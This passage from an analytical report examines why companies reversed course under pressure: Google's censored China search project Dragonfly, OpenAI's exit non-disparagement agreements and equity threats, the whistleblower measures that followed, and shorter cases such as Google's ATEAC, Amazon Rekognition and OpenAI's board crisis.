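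Google's rules tightly restrict analysis of people's searches, and its privacy staff are supposed to review it, but nobody had told them about the analysis for Dragonfly. According to The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation*, at least one engineer had used a key to the site's data interface to harvest queries. The privacy team found out from the August article and confronted the executives in charge of Dragonfly. After a series of discussions, Google told the engineers to stop using the data.

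Google replaced the 265 data with Chinese-language searches by people in countries such as the United States and Malaysia. These differ so much from searches inside China that the Dragonfly team could hardly use them to improve its results. "The 265 data was integral to Dragonfly," one source said, adding that losing access had "stopped progress".

This account of the shutdown depends on two anonymous sources, and the timing is vague. On 9 October, The Intercept's *Leaked Transcript of Private Meeting Contradicts Google's Official Story on China* (2018) reported that engineers were still developing Dragonfly on management's instructions. Either Google did not cut off the data until about two months after the privacy team learned of it, or the engineers kept working for a while without it. Losing the data stopped them from improving the product, but they still had the working version they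 had produced by August.

### Did the project end in December, March or July?

The Intercept reported on 17 December 2018 that work on Dragonfly had effectively ended. Google had moved several groups of engineers to projects for India, Indonesia, Russia, the Middle East and Brazil. Caesar Sengupta, an executive who helped lead Dragonfly, had written to its staff that week or the week before. He told them that "currently we have no plans to launch" and that Google would reassign them to other parts of its budget.

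Some employees outside the project did not believe Dragonfly was over, so they checked Google's code repositories. They told The Intercept (2019) in March that they had found about 500 changes to Dragonfly's code in December and more than 400 in January and February combined. About 100 people were still assigned to its cost centre. But the monthly number of changes had ranged from about 150 to 500 since August 2017, so December was at the top of the range, while January and February averaged little more than 200 a month. This looks more like a team finishing its work and leaving than continued development. Google had told staff to finish their current work before moving, and one source familiar with Dragonfly said, "I still believe the project is dead."

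Later in March, TechNode's *Google is conducting a secret “performance review” of its censored China search* (2019) reported that committees of managers were secretly assessing work on Dragonfly, bypassing Google's usual peer review. A performance review assesses work that staff have already done, so this one shows only that Google was still keeping the details from other employees, although ITPro later described it as secret work starting up again. Google told The Verge that month that no work was happening on Dragonfly.

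Karan Bhatia, a Google vice president, was the first to describe Dragonfly as "terminated", at a Senate hearing on 16 July 2019. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether Google had abandoned the project, and Bhatia replied, "Yes, we have terminated that," according to the transcript in Hawley's *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019). Google then told reporters that this was nothing new. Asked whether Google was ruling out a censored search app in future, a spokesperson repeated that it had no plans to launch one, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Google VP Told The US Senate The Company Has "Terminated" ...*.

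Google most likely decided to stop by mid-December, wound the project down over the winter and used a stronger word for the decision in July. If so, it reversed course on Dragonfly itself, but it conceded nothing on the wider question of censorship, whereas after Maven it had at least published principles. Colin McMillen, an engineer who quit in February 2019, expected the company to try again "in a year or two" under another name.

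### Would Beijing have allowed it?

Google needed the Chinese government's permission to launch and did not have it. On 18 July 2018, two weeks before the leak, Ben Gomes, Google's head of search, told the Dragonfly team that he hoped to launch in six to nine months. But the US-China trade war had slowed Google's talks with officials, and Gomes said the future was very unpredictable. He wanted a version ready to deploy quickly so that Google would not miss its chance, "if it ever comes".

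Sengupta's December message made the project sound even weaker, reminding staff that managers had said in July that "we did not feel we could make much progress right now". If so, Google had begun to lose hope before outsiders knew about Dragonfly, and not because of any protest. But Sengupta was writing after more than four months of bad publicity, when executives had reason to suggest that they had lost enthusiasm without outside pressure. Gomes's remarks are better evidence because he made them in July, to the people working on the project. He thanked them, asked them to continue "for a while longer" and told them their work was extremely important to Google. Beaumont told the same meeting he was fairly confident that, apart from the trade dispute, Chinese government bodies agreed on letting Google back in.

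Chinese officials and state media gave mixed signals about Google's return. The Oman Observer's *Google plans censored version of search engine in China* (2018), a Reuters story, cites a Chinese official who said that the project had no approval and that a launch that year was "very unlikely". Google planned to launch between January and April 2019, so the official's comment did not rule out its plan. A state-run financial newspaper denied that Google was coming back. Detrick (2018), in *China’s State Media Says Google Can Come Back*, described an opinion piece in the state-run People's Daily that welcomed Google's return if it obeyed Chinese law, though the piece soon disappeared from the paper's website. MacroPolo (2018) argued that Google's return would be a propaganda coup for the Communist Party because it would seem to endorse the party's internet controls.

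The sources who described Dragonfly's shutdown in December blamed the lost data and the backlash rather than a refusal from China. Beijing's power to prevent a launch doesn't explain why Google stopped building, because Google had put about 300 people on the project without permission and Gomes planned to finish the product and wait for approval.

### Which pressure did the most?

The leak is the most likely cause of Dragonfly's end. More than 99 percent of Google's staff had not been told about the project, and most learned of it from the news. The senators and human rights groups were reacting to the same reports, and so was the privacy team when it confronted the executives over 265.com. Beaumont was furious about the leak and told colleagues he feared it had ruined the chance of launching in the short term, according to two people familiar with his thinking. This is fairly good evidence,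 even at second hand, because he wanted the launch and had no reason to give the project's critics undue credit. Without the leak, Google would probably have had a finished app by early 2019 and been waiting only for Beijing's approval.

Employees were behind the leak, so staff resistance did matter. But a leak to a reporter takes only a few insiders, so unlike a petition signed by thousands, it can work even if most of their colleagues do nothing. Most of what is known about the project's inner workings comes from one reporter, Ryan Gallagher, whose *Google China Censored Search Coverage* (2018) lists 27 pieces he wrote on the subject between August 2018 and March 2019. Several of his sources plainly disliked the project, and people who oppose a project tend to notice the part opponents played in stopping it.

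Political pressure from Washington made Dragonfly harder to continue. Google's employees had opposed the Pentagon over Maven, but over Dragonfly they wanted the same thing as senators from both parties and the Vice President. Pichai's testimony may also have limited his options. After he told Congress there were no plans to launch, it would have been awkward to keep a large team preparing for one, and Sengupta's message came at about the same time. But Google had been moving the engineers to other data and projects "in recent weeks", so Pichai may just have been announcing a decision that executives had already made.

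There is less evidence that the petitions ended the project. The August signers asked for openness, but Google became more secretive. It closed off documents about Dragonfly and, after someone leaked from the August meeting, stopped remote employees from watching such meetings on their own computers. The November signers asked Google to cancel the project, but only three weeks before The Intercept reported that work had effectively ended, and the privacy dispute had been going on for months by then. Neither Pichai nor Sengupta credited the staff backlash in these statements, although Greene had done so over Maven. The petitions probably still added to the pressure. Two sources familiar with Dragonfly said that the leaks and the backlash inside and outside Google appeared to have forced executives to shelve the launch.

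Beijing's refusal to give permission, the loss of the data and the political damage in Washington might each have been enough to prevent a launch in early 2019. It is clearer why Google stopped development, which it probably would have done even if there had been no petitions, as long as the project had still leaked.

### What could reviewers do that petitioners could not?

Reviewers whose approval a company's rules require have more leverage than petitioners, who have to persuade executives to change their minds. If the reviewers refuse, executives must either comply or openly break the company's own rules. This is a large advantage for a small group, and the privacy and security teams that had worked on Dragonfly in 2017 had six to eight members between them. In 2018 the privacy team took away a dataset the engineers depended on, which a petition with 1,400 signatures had failed to do.

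But the reviewers could object only to how engineers obtained search queries; they didn't decide whether Google would censor results. Kumi Naidoo, Amnesty's secretary general, welcomed the news that Google was shelving Dragonfly but worried that the reason seemed to be internal process rather than human rights. If Google stopped only because it had broken its own procedure, it could resume the project by following that procedure.

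Secrecy also limited what Google's privacy reviewers could do. Beaumont and other executives kept Zunger's team out of key meetings in 2017. Privacy reviewers later approved parts of Dragonfly's code because colleagues told them it involved no user data. After the leak they looked again, found that it did, and felt that the engineers had deliberately misled them. The privacy staff had failed to change the project while it was secret, but they succeeded after the publicity showed them what to look for. The publicity may also have made executives readier to accept a refusal, since Dragonfly was by then an embarrassment and some of them may have been glad of a procedural reason to stop.

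A required approval is also harder to replace than the labour of the engineers who had refused to build Google's air gap. Google could avoid asking for approval, though, and with the 265.com data this worked until a reporter found out.

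## Why did OpenAI stop threatening departing employees' equity?

Press exposure worked much faster on OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, than it had on Dragonfly. People who left OpenAI risked losing equity worth millions of dollars unless they promised never to criticise it. Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox revealed this on 17 May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024). Six days later, OpenAI released most of its former staff from the promise. Exposure was the main cause, and the case for this is stronger than for Dragonfly because nothing else was stopping OpenAI from carrying on.

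### How the threat worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which entitled them to a share of its for-profit arm's future profits. The units vested over time, and employees tended to assume that vested units were theirs for good. According to Vox, equity often made up most of what they expected to earn.

Under the incorporation documents of the holding company that managed the units, a departing employee had 60 days to sign a general release or lose their vested units. A general release is usually a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job, so an employee who noticed the condition when they joined had little reason to worry about it.

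OpenAI's release went much further, requiring anyone who signed it to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the agreement. As Piper reported, even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a violation, and anyone who broke it could lose their equity too. This secrecy kept current staff from finding out what they would have to sign when they left, and made it look as if former colleagues were silent because they had no complaints.

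In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI gave departing employees seven days to sign the exit papers, although the holding company's rules allowed 60. One person asked for another week to review them, but a company representative insisted on the deadline. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity".

Most people signed. When one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead threatened to exclude him from future tender offers, in which a private company lets staff sell their equity to investors. Because OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange, its staff had almost no other way to turn units into money. Someone excluded from every tender offer would still own the units but might never be able to sell them. OpenAI could therefore make this threat and still truthfully say that it had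 never taken back anyone's vested equity.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in the spring of 2024, also refused to sign the exit agreement. He had quit OpenAI after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally smarter than humans). He estimated that the equity he expected to lose was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He didn't yet know what he would want to say about OpenAI, but he wanted to remain free to criticise it. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining, but he had never agreed to keep the exit agreement secret, so he could confirm publicly that refusing to sign it would cost him equity.

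### Six days in May

Piper published the first report on Friday 17 May. Earlier that week, the two leaders of OpenAI's team on long-term AI risks, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Leike wrote that Friday that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and CNBC (2024) reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team.

OpenAI first responded with a statement that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that this was a change from the policy as they understood it. When Piper asked whether the policy had changed, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

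Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May, acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation" and promised to remove it. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote. He said a team had been fixing the paperwork for about a month, and that any former employee worried about an old agreement could contact him. This offer was much weaker than a general release, because each person had to approach him individually about a document they had promised never to mention.

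On 22 May Vox published some of the documents. On 10 April 2023 Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation papers, which gave OpenAI its powers over vested equity. In a signed letter, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, had told a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep the units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement that contained the non-disparagement clause.

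Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman had known about the threat. They are good evidence that he had the chance to know, but he might have signed them without reading them closely, as chief executives often do. Kwon's position was harder to explain. He wrote in a leaked message to staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago", but the letter with his signature stated the condition in one plain sentence. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the incorporation papers without Altman's knowledge, and did not get a direct answer.

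On the day Vox published the documents, OpenAI told current employees that it was changing its exit process, and it wrote to former employees on 23 May. It promised not to cancel vested units, whether or not their owner had signed the exit papers. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release people from those they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". The memo also said OpenAI would not enforce non-solicitation terms, which typically stop former employees from recruiting their old colleagues.

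Under a mutual provision, the company also promises not to criticise the person leaving. Ordinary staff got a standard form, so the people with mutual agreements were probably those senior enough to negotiate. Piper believed they included Sutskever and probably some of the former OpenAI leaders who had founded Anthropic, a rival AI company. If so, the exception covered few people, but they included some of those who knew most about how OpenAI worked.

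### Did OpenAI really release people?

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released "a majority" of past employees from the clauses. Some observers suspected that OpenAI had quietly left out its most prominent critics. Around the end of May, some of them listed more than 500 people who might have signed the agreements and found only five who had publicly said they were free of them.

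Those five were weak evidence of a broken promise, because released people had several reasons to keep quiet. Many did not want to criticise OpenAI or appear in a news story. The ban on revealing the agreement was another reason. One person who had left before OpenAI gave staff equity received an email lifting the non-disparagement clause but not the secrecy clause. That person asked the human resources department for permission before mentioning either clause.

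Piper looked into this and soon said she was "quite confident" that OpenAI had withdrawn the agreements widely. About half a dozen former employees who had spoken to her before the release had all since told her they were free, and many others had confirmed it too. Apart from people with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email. Those who had signed earlier did not always get one, but OpenAI released them if they asked. Her sample was not random, but she had broken the story, so anyone OpenAI had left out would have had good reason to contact her, and she had not heard from anyone in that position.

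Former staff then began to criticise the company under their own names. According to Fortune (2025), twelve of them asked a federal judge in April 2025 to let them submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which they accused it of abandoning its nonprofit roots. They would have been unlikely to do this if they thought a critical remark could still lose them millions of dollars.

The release was less secure legally. The original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties, and OpenAI had just sent emails. Some of them said that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the terms, an intention it could later change. In practice, OpenAI would find it very awkward to sue someone after telling them in writing that it wouldn't, but a cautious person might still have wanted a countersigned document.

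### The remaining threat: who gets to sell

The May memo did not mention tender offers, so former employees had been promised that they would keep their units but not that they could ever sell them. At this point OpenAI had reversed its non-disparagement policy but only partly given up its power over former employees' equity.

In late May, a former employee emailed OpenAI to ask whether it would ever exclude people from tender offers or force them to sell their units back. By 11 June he had received no answer, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024). The article also reported that in at least two tender offers, current employees could sell up to $10 million of equity, while former employees could sell only up to $2 million, usually months later. Former employees working for competitors could not take part in the offers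 and had to sell through separate private deals. OpenAI said it excluded them because the law required it to share sensitive financial information with everyone in the same offer.

Another clause allowed OpenAI to buy back a former employee's units at "fair market value" whenever it chose. Employees had sent the US tax authorities a form valuing each grant of units at $0 when they received it, and some asked whether the company could use that figure to take their equity for nothing. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled vested equity or required anyone to sell at $0, but this did not rule out doing so later.

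The following week, OpenAI changed these rules as well. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that current and former employees, including those who had joined competitors, would have the same sales limit, and that OpenAI would not enforce the buy-back clause. Current employees would still come first if people wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy.

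This exception mattered in the next sale, in December 2024, when the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI equity from about 400 current and former employees, according to *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024). Eligible holders had about $2 billion to sell. Everyone had a nominal limit of $10 million, but only current employees were guaranteed to be able to sell that much. Former employees were guaranteed $2 million, which had been their maximum under the old rules. OpenAI did apply the new rules, which improved the terms for former employees but still favored current ones.

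OpenAI took longer to resolve whether employees could donate their equity to charity. It had sometimes let current employees donate vested equity, with tax benefits, but its June document did not cover donations by former employees. HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025) reported that OpenAI told both groups in November 2025 that they could donate, after a long delay that had frustrated many of them.

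### Why did OpenAI give way?

The timing strongly suggests that press coverage caused the reversal. OpenAI had threatened departing employees' equity for about five years. After Piper's first report, it said it would not carry out the threat and promised new paperwork. When Vox asked about the documents and published them, OpenAI released people from agreements they had already signed. It also changed its share-sale rules after CNBC reported on them. The former employee who had asked privately about the same rules had waited about two weeks without a reply. OpenAI was already considering the subject before CNBC's article and had circulated a summary of its tender process, but the summary kept the restrictions in place.

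The main rival explanation came from Altman and Kwon, who both said that OpenAI was already fixing the problem. Their agreement is weak evidence because they were colleagues, but the account may be partly true. OpenAI's lawyers could well have noticed the clause in April, perhaps because departing employees had started to object to it. If they did, they were slow to act, since exit papers from as late as 29 April still contained the old terms.

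Even if OpenAI was already changing its exit paperwork, it probably wouldn't have gone as far without the press reporting. New paperwork would only help people who left later. Those who had already signed could hardly campaign for their own release, because they had promised not to reveal what they had signed. OpenAI would most likely have changed its forms quietly and left hundreds of former employees believing they could never criticise it.

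Current employees were angry, and Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside the company. An employee who resigned in early June wrote on an internal chat channel that "my trust in them has been completely broken", and asked Altman how anyone could trust him to develop AGI safely if he had failed at something more basic, not threatening departing staff. Unlike Google's drone contract, the exit policy threatened the personal savings of almost everyone at OpenAI. Larry Albukerk, who runs a firm that helps tech workers sell private shares, told CNBC that "employees are going to become ex-employees". Altman also had recent reason to take staff seriously, since their threat to quit had helped restore him as chief executive six months earlier.

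But most of this anger came from the exposure. Bloomberg reported that employees had been raising concerns since Vox's article, and the person who resigned in June said they learned of the threat from the news. Employees are not known to have petitioned or refused to work before OpenAI gave in. Press coverage was enough without an organised staff campaign, because executives could see how recruitment and morale would suffer if people stopped believing that their equity was theirs.

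The agreements may also have been hard to enforce. Under contract law, a promise is generally binding only if the other side gives something in return (known as consideration), and OpenAI offered departing employees only units they had already earned. OpenAI could have argued that the units came with this condition from the start, but a court might not have accepted that a line about a general release gave employees notice of a lifelong ban on criticism. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Lawyers who spoke to CNBC about the share-sale rules had more mixed views. One saw a plausible case against the treatment of people who joined competitors, while Doug Brayley of the law firm Ropes & Gray thought OpenAI was being aggressive but was far from the only private company to do so.

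OpenAI dropped the threat after publicity had made it less effective. The agreements' legal weakness doesn't explain the timing, since they had been just as weak in 2019. They worked mainly by frightening people, and few would risk millions of dollars to test them in court. Once the terms were public, lawyers could examine them and former employees could discuss them with each other, so the threat frightened people much less.

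Conceding also cost OpenAI little money. By its own account it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, so it lost no income and had no one to repay. It did lose a means of keeping its best-informed critics quiet. Fortune (2024) listed other controversies OpenAI faced in the same weeks, including the actor Scarlett Johansson's complaint about a ChatGPT voice that resembled hers and the news that its long-term risk team had not received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. The exit agreements were probably the easiest of these problems to fix. This helps to explain why OpenAI gave in within a week, whereas Google took twelve weeks to give in over Maven.

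There is strong evidence that press exposure caused the reversal, but the press could not have done it alone. In Hirschman's terms, the arrangement let people exit but made them give up their voice, and it stayed secret only as long as everyone signed. Kokotajlo refused to sign and said so publicly. Others, some presumably risking their own equity, then gave Piper hundreds of pages of documents. Without these documents, executives could have answered the first report with a general assurance and an apology, as they tried to do.

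### From exit papers to whistleblower laws

On 4 June, less than two weeks after the release, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven had worked at OpenAI or still did. They argued that insiders were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account while governments lacked effective oversight. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because these laws protect reports of illegal conduct and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

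The signers asked companies to commit to four things:

- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let staff raise such concerns publicly, provided they protected trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed

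OpenAI had already conceded most of the first demand in May. The fourth would have been much harder for any AI company to accept, because it would have let employees sometimes publish the company's secrets. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, which suggests that they still feared retaliation even after the company removed the non-disparagement clause.

Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. In a letter dated 1 July, they asked it to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage employees or investors from taking concerns to regulators, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. This was separate from the issue OpenAI had settled in May, since a company can let former staff criticise it in public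 while its contracts still deter current staff from talking to the government.

The complaint brought in politicians, who had played no visible part in the May reversal. Five senators led by Brian Schatz asked Altman about the employee agreements, Whistleblower Network News reported. On 1 August, Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator who had long worked on whistleblowing, wrote to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and to request copies of the new agreements (Grassley, 2024). He also asked how many employees had sought the company's permission to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and how often the company had granted it.

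California then passed a law, SB 53, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in early 2025 as a bill about AI whistleblowers and public computing resources. He later added safety reporting requirements for the largest developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from using contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law itself, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern. This requirement resembles the second demand in the 2024 letter. But the whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address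 the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a danger may have to rely on older, more general laws.

Grassley and senators from both parties introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, and would protect reports of serious dangers to the public even if no law had been broken. It would also bar employers from using contracts to make people sign these rights away. Congress did not pass it in 2025.

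The exposure of OpenAI's agreements was only one reason for these measures, since Wiener and others had been trying to regulate advanced AI before Piper's first report. But it gave legislators a concrete example of how a company could keep its staff quiet. Both SB 53 and Grassley's bill cover reports to officials or within the company, but neither would protect an employee who gives documents to a journalist, which is how the public learned about OpenAI's exit agreements.

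## What do reversals at other times and companies add?

Maven, Dragonfly and OpenAI's exit agreements each involved several pressures at once, so it is hard to tell how much any one of them contributed. Six shorter cases help to separate the pressures because one factor stands out in each, such as a company that had very little to lose by giving in or a workforce that could leave together.

### Google's ethics council: a concession that cost almost nothing

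On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), a panel of eight outsiders who would meet four times that year to discuss difficult questions under Google's AI Principles. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, gave facial recognition and fairness in machine learning as examples. One of the eight was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

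The council lost a member before Google's staff organised against it. That Saturday the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti said he would not serve, according to BloombergQuint's *Google AI Ethics Council Is Falling Apart After a Week*. On Monday 1 April a group of employees published an open letter asking Google to remove James, whose views they described as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", as Fortune (2019) reported. More than 500 employees had signed by late morning. The total reached nearly 2,500, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council, so we made one*. Google closed the council on Thursday, nine days after launching it.

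The petition was probably the main reason Google closed the council, ATEAC. Google did so three days after the petition began, and no commercial or legal reason has become public. Google said that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted". That environment also included criticism from outside the company, and Acquisti had withdrawn before the petition began.

Google gave up very little, since the council had no customers and had not yet met. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher on the council, wrote that Google never meant it to have executive control. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019), she wrote that the members were going to spend a whole day looking for weaknesses in Google's draft policy on facial recognition. She thought people would be less safe without that meeting, including the disadvantaged groups on whose behalf critics had attacked the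 council.

The employees had asked Google to remove one person, and it dissolved the whole council instead. Dropping only James would have angered conservatives, who already accused Google of political bias, while keeping her would have prolonged the protest. Closing the council avoided both problems but left Google without the outside advisers it had just said it needed. Opinions differed on whether this was a loss. Os Keyes, a doctoral student and one of a dozen experts whom MIT Technology Review consulted, said the episode showed that "direct organizing works". Sam Gregory, of the human rights group Witness, thought any such body needed the authority to refuse projects, which ATEAC never had.

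The episode may have harmed the organisers more than it harmed Google. Later that month Meredith Whittaker, a long-time employee who worked on AI ethics, wrote that after the council closed, the company told her to abandon that work if she wanted to stay. She and a colleague, Claire Stapleton, accused Google of retaliating against staff who organised. Google denied retaliating and said it often reassigned people (Kowitt, 2019, *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*).

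### Amazon: the same demand, two years apart

Amazon's staff objected to a product the company was keen to sell, and they had much less success. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) released documents showing that Amazon was marketing Rekognition, its image analysis software, to police. Rekognition can compare a face in a photograph or video with a database of known faces. More than three dozen organisations joined the ACLU in asking Amazon to stop.

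In June, employees made the same demand in a letter to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive, and also asked that Amazon stop providing cloud services to Palantir because of its work for US immigration authorities (Gray, 2018, *Amazon Employees Want Jeff Bezos to Stop Selling Rekognition to Law Enforcement*). Nineteen shareholders sent a separate letter that week. Amazon responded by pointing to a blog post, which argued that it was wrong to ban a promising technology on the grounds that bad actors might misuse it.

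In October an anonymous employee wrote that more than 450 colleagues had signed a letter to Bezos. At a company-wide meeting in November, someone asked what Amazon was doing about the employees' concerns, and Bezos passed the question to Andy Jassy, the head of its cloud business. Jassy said that executives "feel really great and really strongly" about Rekognition's value to customers, including police, according to the transcript in BuzzFeed News' *Amazon Execs Addressed Concerns About Amazon Rekognition And ICE*. He also said that a company with more than 500,000 employees would have a wide range of opinions. The signers were less than 0.1 percent of the workforce, but many of the others worked in warehouses and may never have heard of the letter.

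Amazon did not yield to outside pressure either. In an ACLU test, Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots, and Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong settings. In May 2019 shareholders voted down a proposal to stop sales to government agencies. That September Jassy was still defending sales to police, and said Amazon would also sell the technology to foreign governments unless US law forbade it. *Amazon Exec Defends Facial Recognition Sales to Law Enforcement* (Boghani, 2020) reported his remarks the following February.

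Less than four months later, on 10 June, Amazon announced that it would bar police from using its facial recognition for a year. The political situation had changed by then. In May, a police officer had murdered George Floyd, a Black man, in Minneapolis, and people were protesting across the United States. On 8 June, IBM told Congress that it was leaving the facial recognition business. The same day, Democrats introduced a police reform bill that would have restricted the use of facial recognition on footage from federal officers' body cameras, according to BloombergQuint's *Amazon to Pause Use of Facial Recognition Software by Police*.

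Amazon's statement mentioned only Congress, which it said "appears ready to take on this challenge" of regulating the technology. This suited Amazon, which had been asking for federal rules since at least 2019 and preferred them to a ban. The timing makes it hard to give the staff letter much credit, because Amazon had refused the same demand about the same product for two years. The national protests are the best explanation for the change. IBM's exit made it easier, since Amazon no longer had to be the first large company to make a concession.

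The employees and the ACLU may still have influenced the form of the concession. By the time companies were looking for ways to respond to the protests, critics had spent two years telling Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to police. In *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*, Vanian (2020) quoted Nicole Ozer of the ACLU, who complained that Amazon had taken that long to act, and Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future, who called the moratorium "nothing more than a public relations stunt".

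Greer expected Amazon to spend the year improving the software and lobbying for weak rules so it could profit from the technology later. Instead, Amazon extended the moratorium "until further notice" in May 2021, according to the Reuters story *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). Congress had still not passed any rules.

The concession outlasted the protests, but it was narrow. According to Computer Weekly, a Justice Department inventory revealed in January 2024 that the FBI was using Rekognition in a scheme called Project Tyr. Amazon denied relaxing the moratorium, which it said applied to face comparison by police departments in criminal investigations. Rekognition has many other functions, so the FBI could use it without violating the moratorium. In 2025 Biometric Update questioned whether such bans were enforceable, noting critics' complaint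 that Amazon had never fully disabled the capability.

### OpenAI's board: what happens when everyone can leave

Nearly all of OpenAI's staff revolted in November 2023 in support of their chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had dismissed him on Friday 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with its members. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day. By Sunday night talks about Altman's return had failed, and the board had chosen Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive.

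Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group. On Monday OpenAI's employees threatened in a letter to follow them unless the whole board resigned and reinstated both men. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman the previous Friday.

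Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, but the fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed. Altman didn't get his board seat back at first, and he accepted an outside investigation of the events. In two days, the employees had won their main demand and most of their others.

The OpenAI employees' threat was much more powerful than the resignations over Maven. About a dozen people gave up good jobs at Google over the drone contract, and the company could carry on without them, whereas losing nearly all its staff would have left OpenAI unable to operate. Microsoft's offer also removed most of the usual drawbacks of quitting, because employees could expect to continue the same work with the same colleagues. In Hirschman's terms, the letter combined voice with exit, because nearly all the staff made a detailed demand and could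 credibly threaten to leave if the board refused.

The directors were also less exposed to financial pressure than most, because they ran a nonprofit and were not supposed to put investors' returns first. In their letter, employees complained that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. If directors who could contemplate that outcome still gave way, an ordinary company board seems very unlikely to hold out.

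But Altman, most of the other executives and the main investors all wanted the same result as the employees, so this case doesn't show that AI staff can get whatever they want by threatening to leave. Anyone hoping to sell equity wanted it too, because OpenAI was arranging a share sale that valued it at about $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that staff had believed the company would collapse unless Altman returned, and that some were afraid of crossing him. Toner was on the losing side, but her account gives a reason to doubt that all 700 people who signed made up their minds independently.

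The threat of mass departure was almost certainly decisive, but it is harder to separate the employees' influence from Microsoft's. Many employees would have had to find jobs separately without Microsoft's offer, and fewer might have signed. Microsoft, in turn, would have had much less to bargain with if it had been hiring only two executives. Staff who protest against a profitable contract are unlikely to get a similar offer, since a rival company big enough to hire them all would probably want the contract too.

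### OpenAI's nonprofit: when officials can say no

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The commercial arm would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit would receive shares in the corporation and work on charitable projects.

Critics demanded that the nonprofit keep control. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now ran a competitor, was already suing over the company's shift toward commercial business, with support from some former employees. In April 2025, former staff, academics and nonprofit organisations asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware in a letter to stop the plan. Community groups in California had also been lobbying their attorney general.

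On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Altman told employees that the company had made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. He did not credit Musk or the former employees.

The explanation is convincing because of the officials' legal power, even though OpenAI had a reason to flatter them, since it still needed their cooperation for the rest of the restructuring. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it had its headquarters, had authority over charitable assets in their states. They could have gone to court to stop the conversion, or delayed it until investors lost patience. SoftBank, which was leading a $40 billion investment round, had reserved the right to invest less if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. A delay could therefore have cost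 OpenAI some of that investment, which gave it a strong reason to find a compromise the officials would accept.

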